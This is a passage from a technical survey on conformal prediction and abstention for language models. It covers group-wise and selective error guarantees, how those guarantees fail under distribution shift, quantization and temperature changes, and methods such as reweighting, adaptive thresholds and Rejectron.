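With fewer than 19 questions from a group, the system must abstain on the whole group. A random sample would need about 2,000 questions to include 99 from a group that makes up 5% of users. The developer could instead collect extra questions from that group, because each group's threshold depends only on its own questions.

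Groups can also be defined by the correct answer. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every sick patient. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a method that limits the miss rate separately for the sick and the healthy. If the calibration set contains too few sick patients, every prediction set includes "sick", so the program can never rule out the disease.

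Researchers have applied group guarantees to language models. Cherian and colleagues suggest grouping medical questions by specialty or by the dataset they come from. If the system reports a 70–80% chance that an answer contains no unsupported claims, then 70–80% of such answers in each group should contain none. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) uses a method that allows groups to overlap, since one question can belong to several. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold vary with features of the question and reports better reliability for subgroups. Using a separate threshold for each group need not make answers much shorter. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines separate thresholds with scores from several models, and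 its system kept substantially more of the text than earlier conformal methods.

### Groups that nobody has named

These methods would not protect the dialect speakers if the developer had never thought of them as a group. Barber and colleagues therefore ask whether a method could, without a list of groups, protect every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population.

A simple way to keep the error rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of patients is to lower the overall limit from α to αδ. Even if all the errors fall on one group of size δ, its error rate is at most α. To guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, this method needs 99.5% coverage overall.

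Barber and colleagues prove that, when no single input has positive probability, essentially no method can do better than this. For a fixed system whose questions each have one right answer, the reason is that the questions it answers wrongly form a group. If they make up a share δ or more of all questions, the error rate in that group is 100%. If they make up less, we can add other questions until the group reaches δ, and the enlarged group's error rate is at most α only if the overall joint error rate is at most αδ.

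The table shows both approaches applied to the 10,000 users. The figures are averages, assuming that the confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Joint limit | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among the 500 dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% overall | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% in each of the two named groups | 9,500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 0.25% overall, with no groups named | 475 | 25 | 9,500 | 5% |

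The dialect speakers get the same protection in the last two rows, but naming the group lets the system answer about 95% of all questions instead of 5%.

Barber and colleagues also consider a compromise that protects only groups of similar people, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Whether this works depends on how many different groups the rule allows. Suppose a developer describes each question by 1,000 continuously varying numbers and protects every group that forms a ball in that space. With fewer than 500 calibration questions, no method that relies only on exchangeability can do essentially better than lowering the overall limit. Their positive result requires about two million questions if each group makes up at least 10% of users, even ignoring a constant that they do not specify.

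Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit how many neighborhoods of similar inputs can have high error rates. Their method draws neighborhoods at random and uses pairs of calibration examples from each. The probability that two independent examples from the same neighborhood are both errors is the square of the local error rate, so the pairs let the method limit the average of that square. If this average is at most 0.1², at most a quarter of neighborhoods can have an error rate of 20% or more, whereas an ordinary 10% limit on the average error rate would allow up to half. Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, a shellfish, but not on language models.

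### Answers that someone has selected

Selecting cases by their predictions can also create a group with an error rate far above the average. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from drug discovery, where a model predicts whether a compound will act on a disease target. The prediction sets had a nominal error rate of 1%. But among the compounds whose set contained only "active", the ones a chemist would want to follow up, more than 30% of the sets were wrong. This is possible because the few errors that a 1% limit permits can fall mostly on the selected compounds.

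A system that abstains makes a selection of this kind whenever it decides to answer, so a joint limit does not imply the same selective limit. A related measure, the false coverage rate, is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction set misses the correct answer, with the share counted as zero when nothing is selected. Jin and Ren note that limiting this rate does not solve the problem for a single new case, because any ordinary conformal guarantee already limits it.

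The remedy is to calibrate only on questions that the same rule would have selected. If the rule does not depend on the order of the questions, the selected calibration questions and the selected new question are still exchangeable. Calibrating this way is easy if each question is selected on its own, as in "select every question about medication". It is harder if selection depends on how new cases compare with each other, as in "select the 10 most promising of these 100 compounds". For such rules, Jin and Ren put each calibration compound in the new compound's place and keep it if the rule would then have selected it.

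This gives reliable prediction sets for the selected questions, but a set may contain several answers. If the system then abstains whenever a set contains more than one, it has made a second selection, and the guarantee no longer covers the answers that remain. The binomial bounds avoid this problem because they limit the error rate among the answers the system gives.

Even a selective limit does not cover selections that users make afterwards. Suppose a system gives a bank 1,000 answers about loan applications with a selective error rate of 5%, and the bank acts only on the 60 that recommend approval. All 50 errors could be among those 60. A developer that knows the bank's rule can calibrate separately on recommendations to approve, but it cannot do this for a rule it doesn't know.

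## Where do the guarantees break when conditions change?

The guarantees described so far assume that the calibration questions and users' questions come from the same source, and that the same unchanged system answers both. Either assumption can fail after deployment, for example when users ask about new topics or engineers compress the model to save memory.

### The step that needs exchangeability

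Take the earlier example of split conformal prediction, with 99 calibration questions and a 90% target. The prediction set misses the correct answer only if the new question's misfit is one of the ten largest among all 100. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, call the questions in this group "strange" and divide the proof into two steps:

1. At most ten of the 100 questions are strange, so the average question has at most a 10% chance of being strange. This is arithmetic and holds for any data.
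2. The new question is no likelier to be strange than the average question. This step needs exchangeability.

After a shift, there are still at most ten strange questions, but the new question could be among them every time. If the new question is always harder for the model than all the calibration questions, it has the largest misfit and the set misses the correct answer every time.

Conformal risk control fails at the same point. With 1,000 questions and a 5% limit, the hypothetical threshold in its proof still allows at most 50 wrong answers, but the new question may have more than a 5% chance of being among those answered wrongly. The binomial bounds fail because they estimate the error rate on the old questions, which may differ from the rate on new ones.

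### How much a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Barber and colleagues use this distance to limit the damage. Swap the new question with calibration question i, and let dᵢ be the distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after the swap. The new question now occupies position i, and the chance that the question in that position is strange has changed by at most dᵢ. Averaging over all positions gives

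> coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1).

If the questions are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the average distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee falls to 70%.

This distance is between whole sequences, but a developer would more naturally compare one calibration question with one new question. If the distance between those two is 0.2 and the questions are independent, swapping them changes two positions, so the sequences can differ by up to 2 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.36. The bound then guarantees only 54%.

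Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, show that this doubling is unnecessary if the questions are independent, the calibration questions all come from one source, and no two misfits are equal. The threshold then depends only on the calibration questions, and the new question's chance of exceeding any given threshold changes by at most 0.2, so the guarantee is 70%.

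Their bound uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new misfits, which is the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the shares of each that fall below the cutoff. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance, and it is unaffected by changes in the questions that don't change the distribution of misfits. Suppose a developer calibrates on English questions and then receives only French ones. The total variation distance between the questions is 1, but if the correct answers' misfits follow the same distribution in both languages, coverage remains 90%. The developer cannot check whether the distributions match without knowing some of the correct answers in French.

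A shift can lower coverage by the full 20 points if it replaces questions whose prediction sets contain the correct answer with questions whose sets miss it. Often the loss is smaller, and easier questions can even raise coverage. The bound can also be far below the actual coverage. Suppose 500 of 999 calibration questions date from before a complete change of topic. Their distances can all be 1, so the bound of Barber and colleagues guarantees only 40%. But even if all 500 old misfits are smaller than the other 499, the threshold is still the 400th smallest of those 499, which gives 80% coverage.

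The same reasoning applies to error rates. If a system has a joint error rate of 3%, a distance of 0.2 can raise it to 23%. Because the increase is added to the original rate, it is proportionally largest for strict limits. For example, a distance of 0.02 can raise an error rate of 0.1% to 2.1%.

For the selective error rate, we have to divide the loss by the answer rate:

> selective error rate after the shift ≤ selective error rate before + d / answer rate before.

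A selective guarantee is more fragile when the system answers rarely. At an answer rate of 60%, a distance of 0.2 can raise the selective error rate from 5% to 38%. At an answer rate of 10%, a distance of just 0.05 can raise it from 5% to 55%.

All these bounds are useful only if the distance is small. Barber and colleagues note that if the new data do not resemble the old at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

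### When the questions change

The clearest experiments on changing data come from outside language. Barber and colleagues predicted how much electricity would pass between two Australian states, using records from 1996 to 1999. Standard conformal prediction achieved 85% coverage on average against a 90% target, and less during a long period when the transfers were more erratic. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage rose to 90%.

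They also predicted the change in Democratic votes between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, county by county. They used the counties in the Eastern time zone, where polls close early, to predict the rest of the country. Coverage was 74% with one standard method and 78% with another, again with a target of 90%.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method that deletes doubtful claims from language models' long answers. The models received a reference text with each question, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The questions were requests for biographies (FActScore), 1,050 competition mathematics problems (MATH-1K) and 1,000 search-engine queries (NQ-1K). Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M, took turns writing the answers and scoring the claims in them.

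Chen and colleagues calibrated each system twice, using 50 examples each time. The matched set contained the same model's answers to questions like those in the test. The mismatched set contained GPT-4's answers from the earlier study by Mohri and Hashimoto. With mismatched calibration, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, this happened mainly at high targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics.

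The experiment changed more than the questions. A different model wrote the mismatched answers, and people labeled the claims in them, whereas GPT-5-nano labeled the claims in the test. The result is better evidence that a developer who replaces the model cannot keep the old calibration set.

With Qwen3-4B, some scoring methods seemed to meet the target despite the mismatch. These used entailment models, small programs that judge whether a reference text supports a claim. But they deleted far more true claims to do so, and they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B.

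The usual measure of success hides this problem because it counts an answer with no claims left as factual. Suppose a system deletes everything from 70 of 100 answers, and 20 of the other 30 contain no false claims. The usual measure gives a rate of 90%, but the rate among the non-empty answers is only 67%. Chen and colleagues therefore also report this second rate and the share of answers that are not empty. Two further measures of usefulness are how many of the shortened answers contain enough correct information to answer the question, and how many of the originally sufficient answers remain sufficient after the deletions.

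In another test, the researchers replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. The share of answers without false claims fell sharply as they replaced more, and in mathematics it fell rapidly even when they replaced 10%.

A developer who expects such claims can add them to the calibration set. When a quarter of the test claims were replacements, using the same proportion in the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. When replacements made up only 10% of the calibration set, the success rate remained far below the target. The developer therefore has to predict the size of the shift as well as its kind.

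### When the model's settings or surroundings change

Confidence scores can also change while the questions, the correct answers and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied two settings that have this effect, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and a low temperature concentrates it on the most likely ones.

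Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia at temperature 1 and gives Sydney a probability of 55%, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 10%. The developer calibrated at this temperature and found that the prediction set should include every answer with a probability of at least 30%. The set therefore contains Sydney and Canberra, and the system abstains because it answers only when the set has one member.

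Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives Sydney 70%, Canberra 28% and Melbourne 2%. The set now contains only Sydney, so the system gives a wrong answer. The model still ranks the three cities in the same order, but the old threshold no longer suits its probabilities.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests. They combined three levels of quantization with four temperatures, for 12 settings. The table shows average coverage across the eight models at the strongest quantization and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% coverage target.

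| Test | Calibrated at the same setting | Calibrated at another setting, average | Calibrated at another setting, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth test, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models fell below the target in the worst case.

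The size of the effect is hard to predict for any one model. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that, at the strongest quantization and averaged over the temperatures at which the models ran, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

They conclude that changing either setting is enough to cause damage. The averages do not establish this for quantization, because nine of the 11 mismatched settings also had a different temperature.

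A developer who knows the final settings can calibrate at those settings, and coverage in the matched column is close to 90% throughout. The guarantee can break if the settings change after calibration, for instance when an operator compresses the model to serve more users or lets users choose the temperature.

Other text shown with the question can have a similar effect. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models that had been answering alone saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

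### When rare failures become common

The failures in the impossibility proofs may be rare, but their frequency depends on which questions people ask. The system that answers questions 0 to 19 correctly and every later one wrongly made about one error per million questions. If question 20 comes to make up 1% of all questions asked, the error rate rises to about 1%, and a user who asks only question 20 gets a wrong answer every time.

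Any system that gives at least one wrong answer has an error rate of 100% under some distribution of questions. This is consistent with the total variation bound, which limits the error rate on a new source to the old error rate plus the distance between the two sources. If a system answers 5% of the calibration source's questions wrongly, a new source that contains only those questions is at a distance of 0.95 from the old one, so the bound is 5% plus 95%, or 100%.

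*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that a guarantee that holds for each question separately also holds for every mix of questions, as long as the relationship between questions and correct answers stays the same. The converse is also true, because a mix can consist of one question repeated. A guarantee that holds under every change in the mix must therefore hold for each question separately, and no informative method can provide that without further assumptions.

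A program that answers only when it has found a valid proof does not face this problem, because no choice of questions can make it give a wrong answer. The inputs that Imamura or Panigrahy and Sharan construct can only make it abstain, although it would answer nothing if users asked only those questions. A system that relies on a confidence threshold usually still gives some wrong answers, and a shift can leave it facing only the questions it answers wrongly.

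In another kind of shift, the questions stay the same but the correct answers change. A calibration set with the new answers would reveal the errors, but if the facts change after calibration, for example because a country elects a new president, the developer's labels will be out of date. This resembles the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues, except that their argument chooses the correct answers to contradict the model, whereas the errors from real changes are usually limited to the answers that have become outdated.

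### Why confident errors are the dangerous case

An abstention rule depends only on the confidence score. When a shift in conditions produces wrong answers, the system abstains more if their scores are low, but the answers reach the user if their scores are high.

Take the system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions, and suppose a new topic replaces 200 of the questions it used to answer correctly with 200 that the model gets wrong. If it had to answer everything, its accuracy would fall from 67% to 47%. If it may abstain, the effect depends on how confident it is in the new wrong answers.

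| Situation | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answer rate | Joint error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 570 | 30 | 400 | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| New errors have low confidence | 370 | 30 | 600 | 40% | 3% | 7.5% |
| New errors have high confidence | 370 | 230 | 400 | 60% | 23% | 38% |

In the last row, both error rates have risen as far as the bounds permit for a distance of 0.2, but the answer rate has not changed. A developer who monitored only the abstention rate would miss the increase in errors.

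Even in the middle row, where the system abstains on every new error, it exceeds a 5% selective limit because the 30 old errors now make up a larger share of the answers.

A model's abstention rate does not change when its facts become outdated. If the model, its settings and the questions stay the same, it gives the same answers with the same confidence after an election as before. Suppose it answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 570 right, and then 100 of those 570 answers become wrong. The selective error rate rises from 5% to 22%, while the answer rate stays at 60%.

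A system can abstain less as it becomes less reliable. In the Australia example, lowering the temperature turned an abstention into a wrong answer. Hu and Su report that some systems meant to refer uncertain cases to a person instead became confident enough to act on the other agents' wrong answer.

A stricter threshold helps only if the new errors have lower scores than many of the right answers. If the new errors have the highest scores, a stricter threshold raises the selective error rate.

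## Can abstention still protect a system when the data shift?

A developer can often restore a guarantee after a shift, but only with extra information. Some methods require knowledge of how the mix of questions has changed. Others require the correct answers soon after the system responds, or a limit on what the correct answers could be.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the correct answer to each question stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to this case by weighting each calibration question by its probability in the new source divided by its probability in the old one. Questions of the kinds that have become more common therefore count for more.

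Suppose that 900 of 1,000 calibration questions are general and 100 are legal, but half of users' questions will be legal. The share of general questions falls from 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5/9, and the share of legal questions rises from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5. Only the ratio matters, so each general question can count as 1 and each legal question as 9, which gives the calibration set a total weight of 900 + 9 × 100 = 1,800. The method adds the weight of the new question and treats its misfit as infinitely large. For 90% coverage, it then takes the lowest threshold that leaves at most 10% of the total weight above it.

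| Method | Threshold | General questions missed | Legal questions missed | Miss rate with 10% legal questions | Miss rate with 50% legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 6% | 45% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| Weighted | 0.95 | 2% | 17% | 3.5% | 9.5% |

In the second row, 18 general and 17 legal calibration questions lie above the threshold. Their weight is 18 + 9 × 17 = 171, and a new legal question adds 9, for a total of 180 out of 1,809. The higher threshold lets more candidate answers into the set, so a system that answers only when the set has one member will usually abstain more. The guarantee still holds only on average, and the sets miss the correct answer far more often on legal questions than on general ones.

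Weighting also makes the result vary more by chance, because a few heavily weighted questions have a large influence. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted questions give only as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. When they changed the mix of measurements, coverage without weighting fell from 90% to 82%. Weighting raised it to 91%, but coverage varied more between random splits of the data.

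The researchers knew the right weights in that test because they had created the shift themselves. A developer usually has to estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish new questions from calibration questions, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the classifier gives a question a probability p of being new, the question's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

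The calibration set must also contain the kinds of question that users will ask. If only one of the 1,000 calibration questions were legal, a new legal question would carry a third of the total weight. More than 10% of the weight would then lie above any finite threshold, so the prediction set would contain every possible answer and the system would abstain.

A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can use a method from *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), which provides coverage for every reweighting of the questions in a class chosen in advance. The class has to be limited, because exact coverage under every possible reweighting would require a separate guarantee for each question.

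### Estimating the weights for language models

Text prompts vary in so many ways that a classifier cannot estimate the weights reliably. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and estimates the weights from these. This requires a batch of prompts from the new domain, but no answers to them.

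Even then, a new prompt unlike all the calibration prompts could receive so large a weight that its set would contain every answer. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt. This makes the sets more informative but removes a safeguard, because Tibshirani's version would have made the system abstain on these unfamiliar prompts.

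The guarantee is weaker too. It has the same form as the bound of Barber and colleagues for data that are not exchangeable, except that each calibration question's distance counts in proportion to the question's weight. The loss of coverage is small if the model's misfits behave similarly on the heavily weighted questions and the new one, but a developer cannot check this without correct answers from the new domain.

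Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for a total of 272 pairs. Under ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised the median coverage for all 16 models with only modestly larger sets, though some pairs still fell below the target. It helped most where ordinary coverage was worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate, so it did more than enlarge every set.

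### Adjusting the threshold after every question

Reweighting cannot help if the correct answers themselves change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift and instead correct the threshold as errors occur. Let αₜ be the miss rate that the system aims for on question t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

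> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. With a 10% target and the step size used in their experiments, 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005.

For any sequence of questions and answers, even one chosen by an adversary, the average miss rate over T questions then satisfies

> |average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

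If αₜ starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the average is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 questions and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

The proof does not use probability. When αₜ drops below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises. When αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Therefore αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which bounds its total change. That change is γ times the sum of the differences α − errₜ, so the sum is also bounded, and the average difference shrinks toward zero as T grows.

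Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate. With a fixed αₜ, the prediction sets for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the update, coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by no more than would be expected by chance, and the method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined.

A stock's price soon shows whether the prediction was right. Chatbots rarely get such feedback, because users who already knew the correct answer would have little reason to ask. The update also needs the correct answer when the system abstains, because it depends on whether the set contained that answer.

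Even with perfect feedback, the system can meet the bound without being useful. Suppose a shift makes the model extremely confident in a wrong answer to every question. At any finite threshold, the set contains only that wrong answer, so the system gives it. After 23 wrong answers, αₜ is below zero, and the system refuses every question until enough refusals, which count as successes, have brought αₜ back up. From then on, it gives one wrong answer for every nine refusals. Over 1,000 questions, it gives 120 wrong answers and no right ones. Its joint error rate is 12%, well within the bound, but its selective error rate is 100%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream.

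### Refusing questions that the training data do not settle

Another line of research assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known, limited class, and uses this to guarantee few errors on arbitrary new questions without needing their correct answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies yes-or-no questions. The learner receives labeled questions from an old source and unlabeled questions from a new one, which can be completely different.

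Suppose the correct answer is "yes" at or above some cutoff, and the training examples include a "no" at 0.4 and a "yes" at 0.6. The learner chooses a cutoff of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.6 fits the examples equally well but gives the opposite answer between 0.5 and 0.6. If many new questions are in that range, the learner should refuse to answer there.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class of rules:

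1. Train a rule on the labeled questions.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with it on all the training questions but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new questions, counting only those not yet refused.
3. Refuse every question on which the two rules disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such rule exists.

The correct rule is in the class and agrees with all the training data. If the trained rule still gave wrong answers to more than a fraction ε of the new questions, the correct rule would meet the criteria in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

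How much data this takes depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of questions for which the rules in the class allow every combination of yes and no. For cutoffs, d = 1, because no cutoff gives "yes" to a lower number and "no" to a higher one. With n labeled and n unlabeled questions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the joint error rate on the new source is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on the old source is at most ε*, where

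> ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10 and 100,000 questions of each kind, the error rate is at most 20% and the abstention rate at most 10%, at 95% confidence. With 10 million of each kind, the limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. No algorithm can do much better in general, because for some classes and sources the sum of the two rates must be of order √(d/n).

The abstention rate can be higher on the new source than on the old one by up to the total variation distance between the two sources. A distance of 0.2 can therefore add up to 20 percentage points to the abstention rate, but the limit on errors still holds. With an ordinary confidence threshold, the same shift could add 20 points to the joint error rate instead. If the two sources do not overlap, the system may abstain on every new question.

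A version of the theorem holds even if an adversary inspects the trained rule and then chooses all the new questions. An adversary who finds one wrong answer could repeat that question a thousand times, and a system that evaluated each question separately would be wrong every time. Rejectron processes the whole batch before it answers, so the repetition makes the disagreement large enough to detect. Waiting for a full batch is feasible for a nightly check of uploaded images, but not for a chatbot, which has to respond at once.

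Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) reports that such guarantees are impossible without both the unlabeled questions and the option to abstain. It also gives an algorithm that needs a less powerful learning procedure than Rejectron does, but even this requirement can be hard to meet. Rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present" are easy to learn when the data do not shift, but an efficient method for learning them with such guarantees under shift would also solve a learning problem that had long been open by 2021.

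### Questions inserted by an adversary

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that must respond to one question at a time. Some questions come from an ordinary source, but an adversary can insert any number of others without marking them. The system learns the correct answer after each question. Any wrong answer counts as a mistake, and so does abstaining on an ordinary question, but abstaining on an inserted one does not.

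Without abstention, an adversary can make a system err indefinitely, even when the correct rule is a simple cutoff. The adversary keeps asking about a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". Whichever answer the system gives, some cutoff that fits the known cases makes it wrong, much as in the diagonal argument.

With abstention, this attack soon stops working if the system knows how ordinary questions are distributed. The system tracks the interval in which the cutoff could still lie. For a question in that interval, it gives the answer that, if wrong, would at least halve the share of ordinary questions the interval contains. After at most 20 errors, the interval contains less than one ordinary question in a million, and the system abstains on everything inside it. Over a million questions, it makes at most 20 errors and, on average, less than one needless abstention,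 however many questions the adversary inserts. Goel and colleagues prove that, for any class of VC dimension d, the total number of mistakes over T questions is at most on the order of d² log T.

Guarantees are much weaker if the system does not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, give an algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its questions in advance. They also describe a class of VC dimension 1 for which an adversary can force any system, over T questions, to give at least T^a/32 wrong answers or abstain needlessly at least T^(1−a)/2 times, for any a between 0 and 1. With a million questions and a = 1/2, that is at least 31 wrong answers or 500 needless abstentions on average.

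### Is there a known class of correct answers?

These theorems come closest to addressing the worst case, since they limit errors even when an adversary chooses the questions. But they all require a limited class of rules, and all except the most recent also require the correct rule to be in that class.

This is plausible for some narrow tasks, such as a filter that sorts messages by a few measurable features, but much less plausible for a chatbot. The class of all computable rules, from which Xu and colleagues draw their formal worlds, has infinite VC dimension, so the theorems do not apply to it.

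Unrelated facts cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose each question is whether one of 1,000 people was born in the first half of the year. Every combination of answers is possible, so d is at least 1,000. The formula for Rejectron then requires about 60 million labeled examples to limit the error rate to 10%, although a list of the 1,000 birthdays would answer every question.

A developer might instead assume that some neural network of a given size computes the correct rule. The VC dimension d of the class of such networks is typically at least comparable to the number of weights. If d is a billion, the formula requires about 10¹⁴ labeled questions for the same 10% limit. The true requirement may be lower, but the theorem does not show this.

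The theorems of Goldwasser and Goel also assume that the correct rule never changes, so they do not cover facts that become outdated. Their assumption that the class contains this rule must hold almost exactly. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both the old and the new questions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

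Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops the assumption in the setting where an adversary inserts questions, so the correct answers can be arbitrary. The class can consist of neural networks whose units switch on or off at a threshold. With suitable settings, both the needless abstentions and the errors beyond those of the best rule in the class grow as T^(2/3) over T questions, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the class. For a million questions, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the questions. But the guarantee is relative to the best rule, so if that rule is wrong on 30% of the questions, the system may be too.

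### Certificates for known kinds of shift

A more practical approach is to collect labeled examples of each kind of shift and calibrate separately for each. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to language models that choose from a list of options, as when software sends a customer's request to the right department. For each known kind of data, the method uses fixed sequence testing and exact binomial bounds to find a threshold that keeps the selective error rate within a limit with 90% confidence. This guarantee holds only if later questions of that kind are exchangeable with the calibration questions. The paper states that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

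The researchers tested four kinds of shift: new subject areas, changes in how often each option is correct, requests that no option fits, and altered lists of options. For each, the system used its strictest threshold, and the researchers simply counted how often it failed. The table shows results for two models with a 10% limit, on nine shifted test sets with three training runs each. All thresholds came from other data.

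| Model and method | Answer rate | Selective error rate | Tests above the limit, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, highest option probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one-member prediction sets | 54% | 24.5% | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, SHIFT-JEV | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest option probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, one-member prediction sets | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |

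SHIFT-JEV's learned confidence score clearly helped the smaller model but not the larger one. The average error rates also understate how often its answers were wrong, because a test set on which the system answered nothing counts as having no errors. When the error limit was 5%, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded it, but it answered 0% of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, it abstained only about 40% of the time.

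New labels helped in some cases. In one run, Saeed and colleagues trained the model further where that improved it, then set new thresholds using 160 labeled examples of each new kind of question. The larger model then answered 67% of a set that included requests that fit none of the options, with 3.5% errors. On financial news, however, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong.

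A certificate may be unreliable even without a shift if few calibration sets are good enough to produce one. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, points out that 90% confidence limits bad certificates to 10% of all calibration attempts, but doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are bad. If 1,000 developers calibrate and only 100 obtain a certificate, all 100 could be bad. In one simulation, the standard method issued a bad certificate in at most 0.3% of attempts, but up to 69% of the certificates it issued were bad. Balaji also found, on seven open models, that after a shift to a new test, the error rate among accepted answers followed the model's overall error rate on that test.

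### What remains without labels or assumptions

When a shift makes questions harder, a system must abstain more to keep the same selective error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower limit. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions when forced to answer, and the selective limit is α, then

> abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Suppose a model would get 24% of questions wrong if it answered them all (μ), and at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong (α). For every 1,000 questions, it can give its 760 right answers and at most 84 wrong ones, so it must abstain on at least 156, even if its confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one. If a shift raises μ to 42%, it must abstain on at least 356. If the scores carry no information, the only rule valid for every source is to abstain on everything.

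An arbitrary shift can produce this last case for any system. Suppose a developer has no correct answers from the new source and assumes nothing about it. The shift may have changed the answers even to familiar questions, so the limits derived earlier for questions missing from the calibration set apply to every question. Under a 5% joint limit, the system must abstain on at least 90% of yes-or-no questions, and under a selective limit below 50%, it must abstain on everything.

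## What can be certified about a deployed model?

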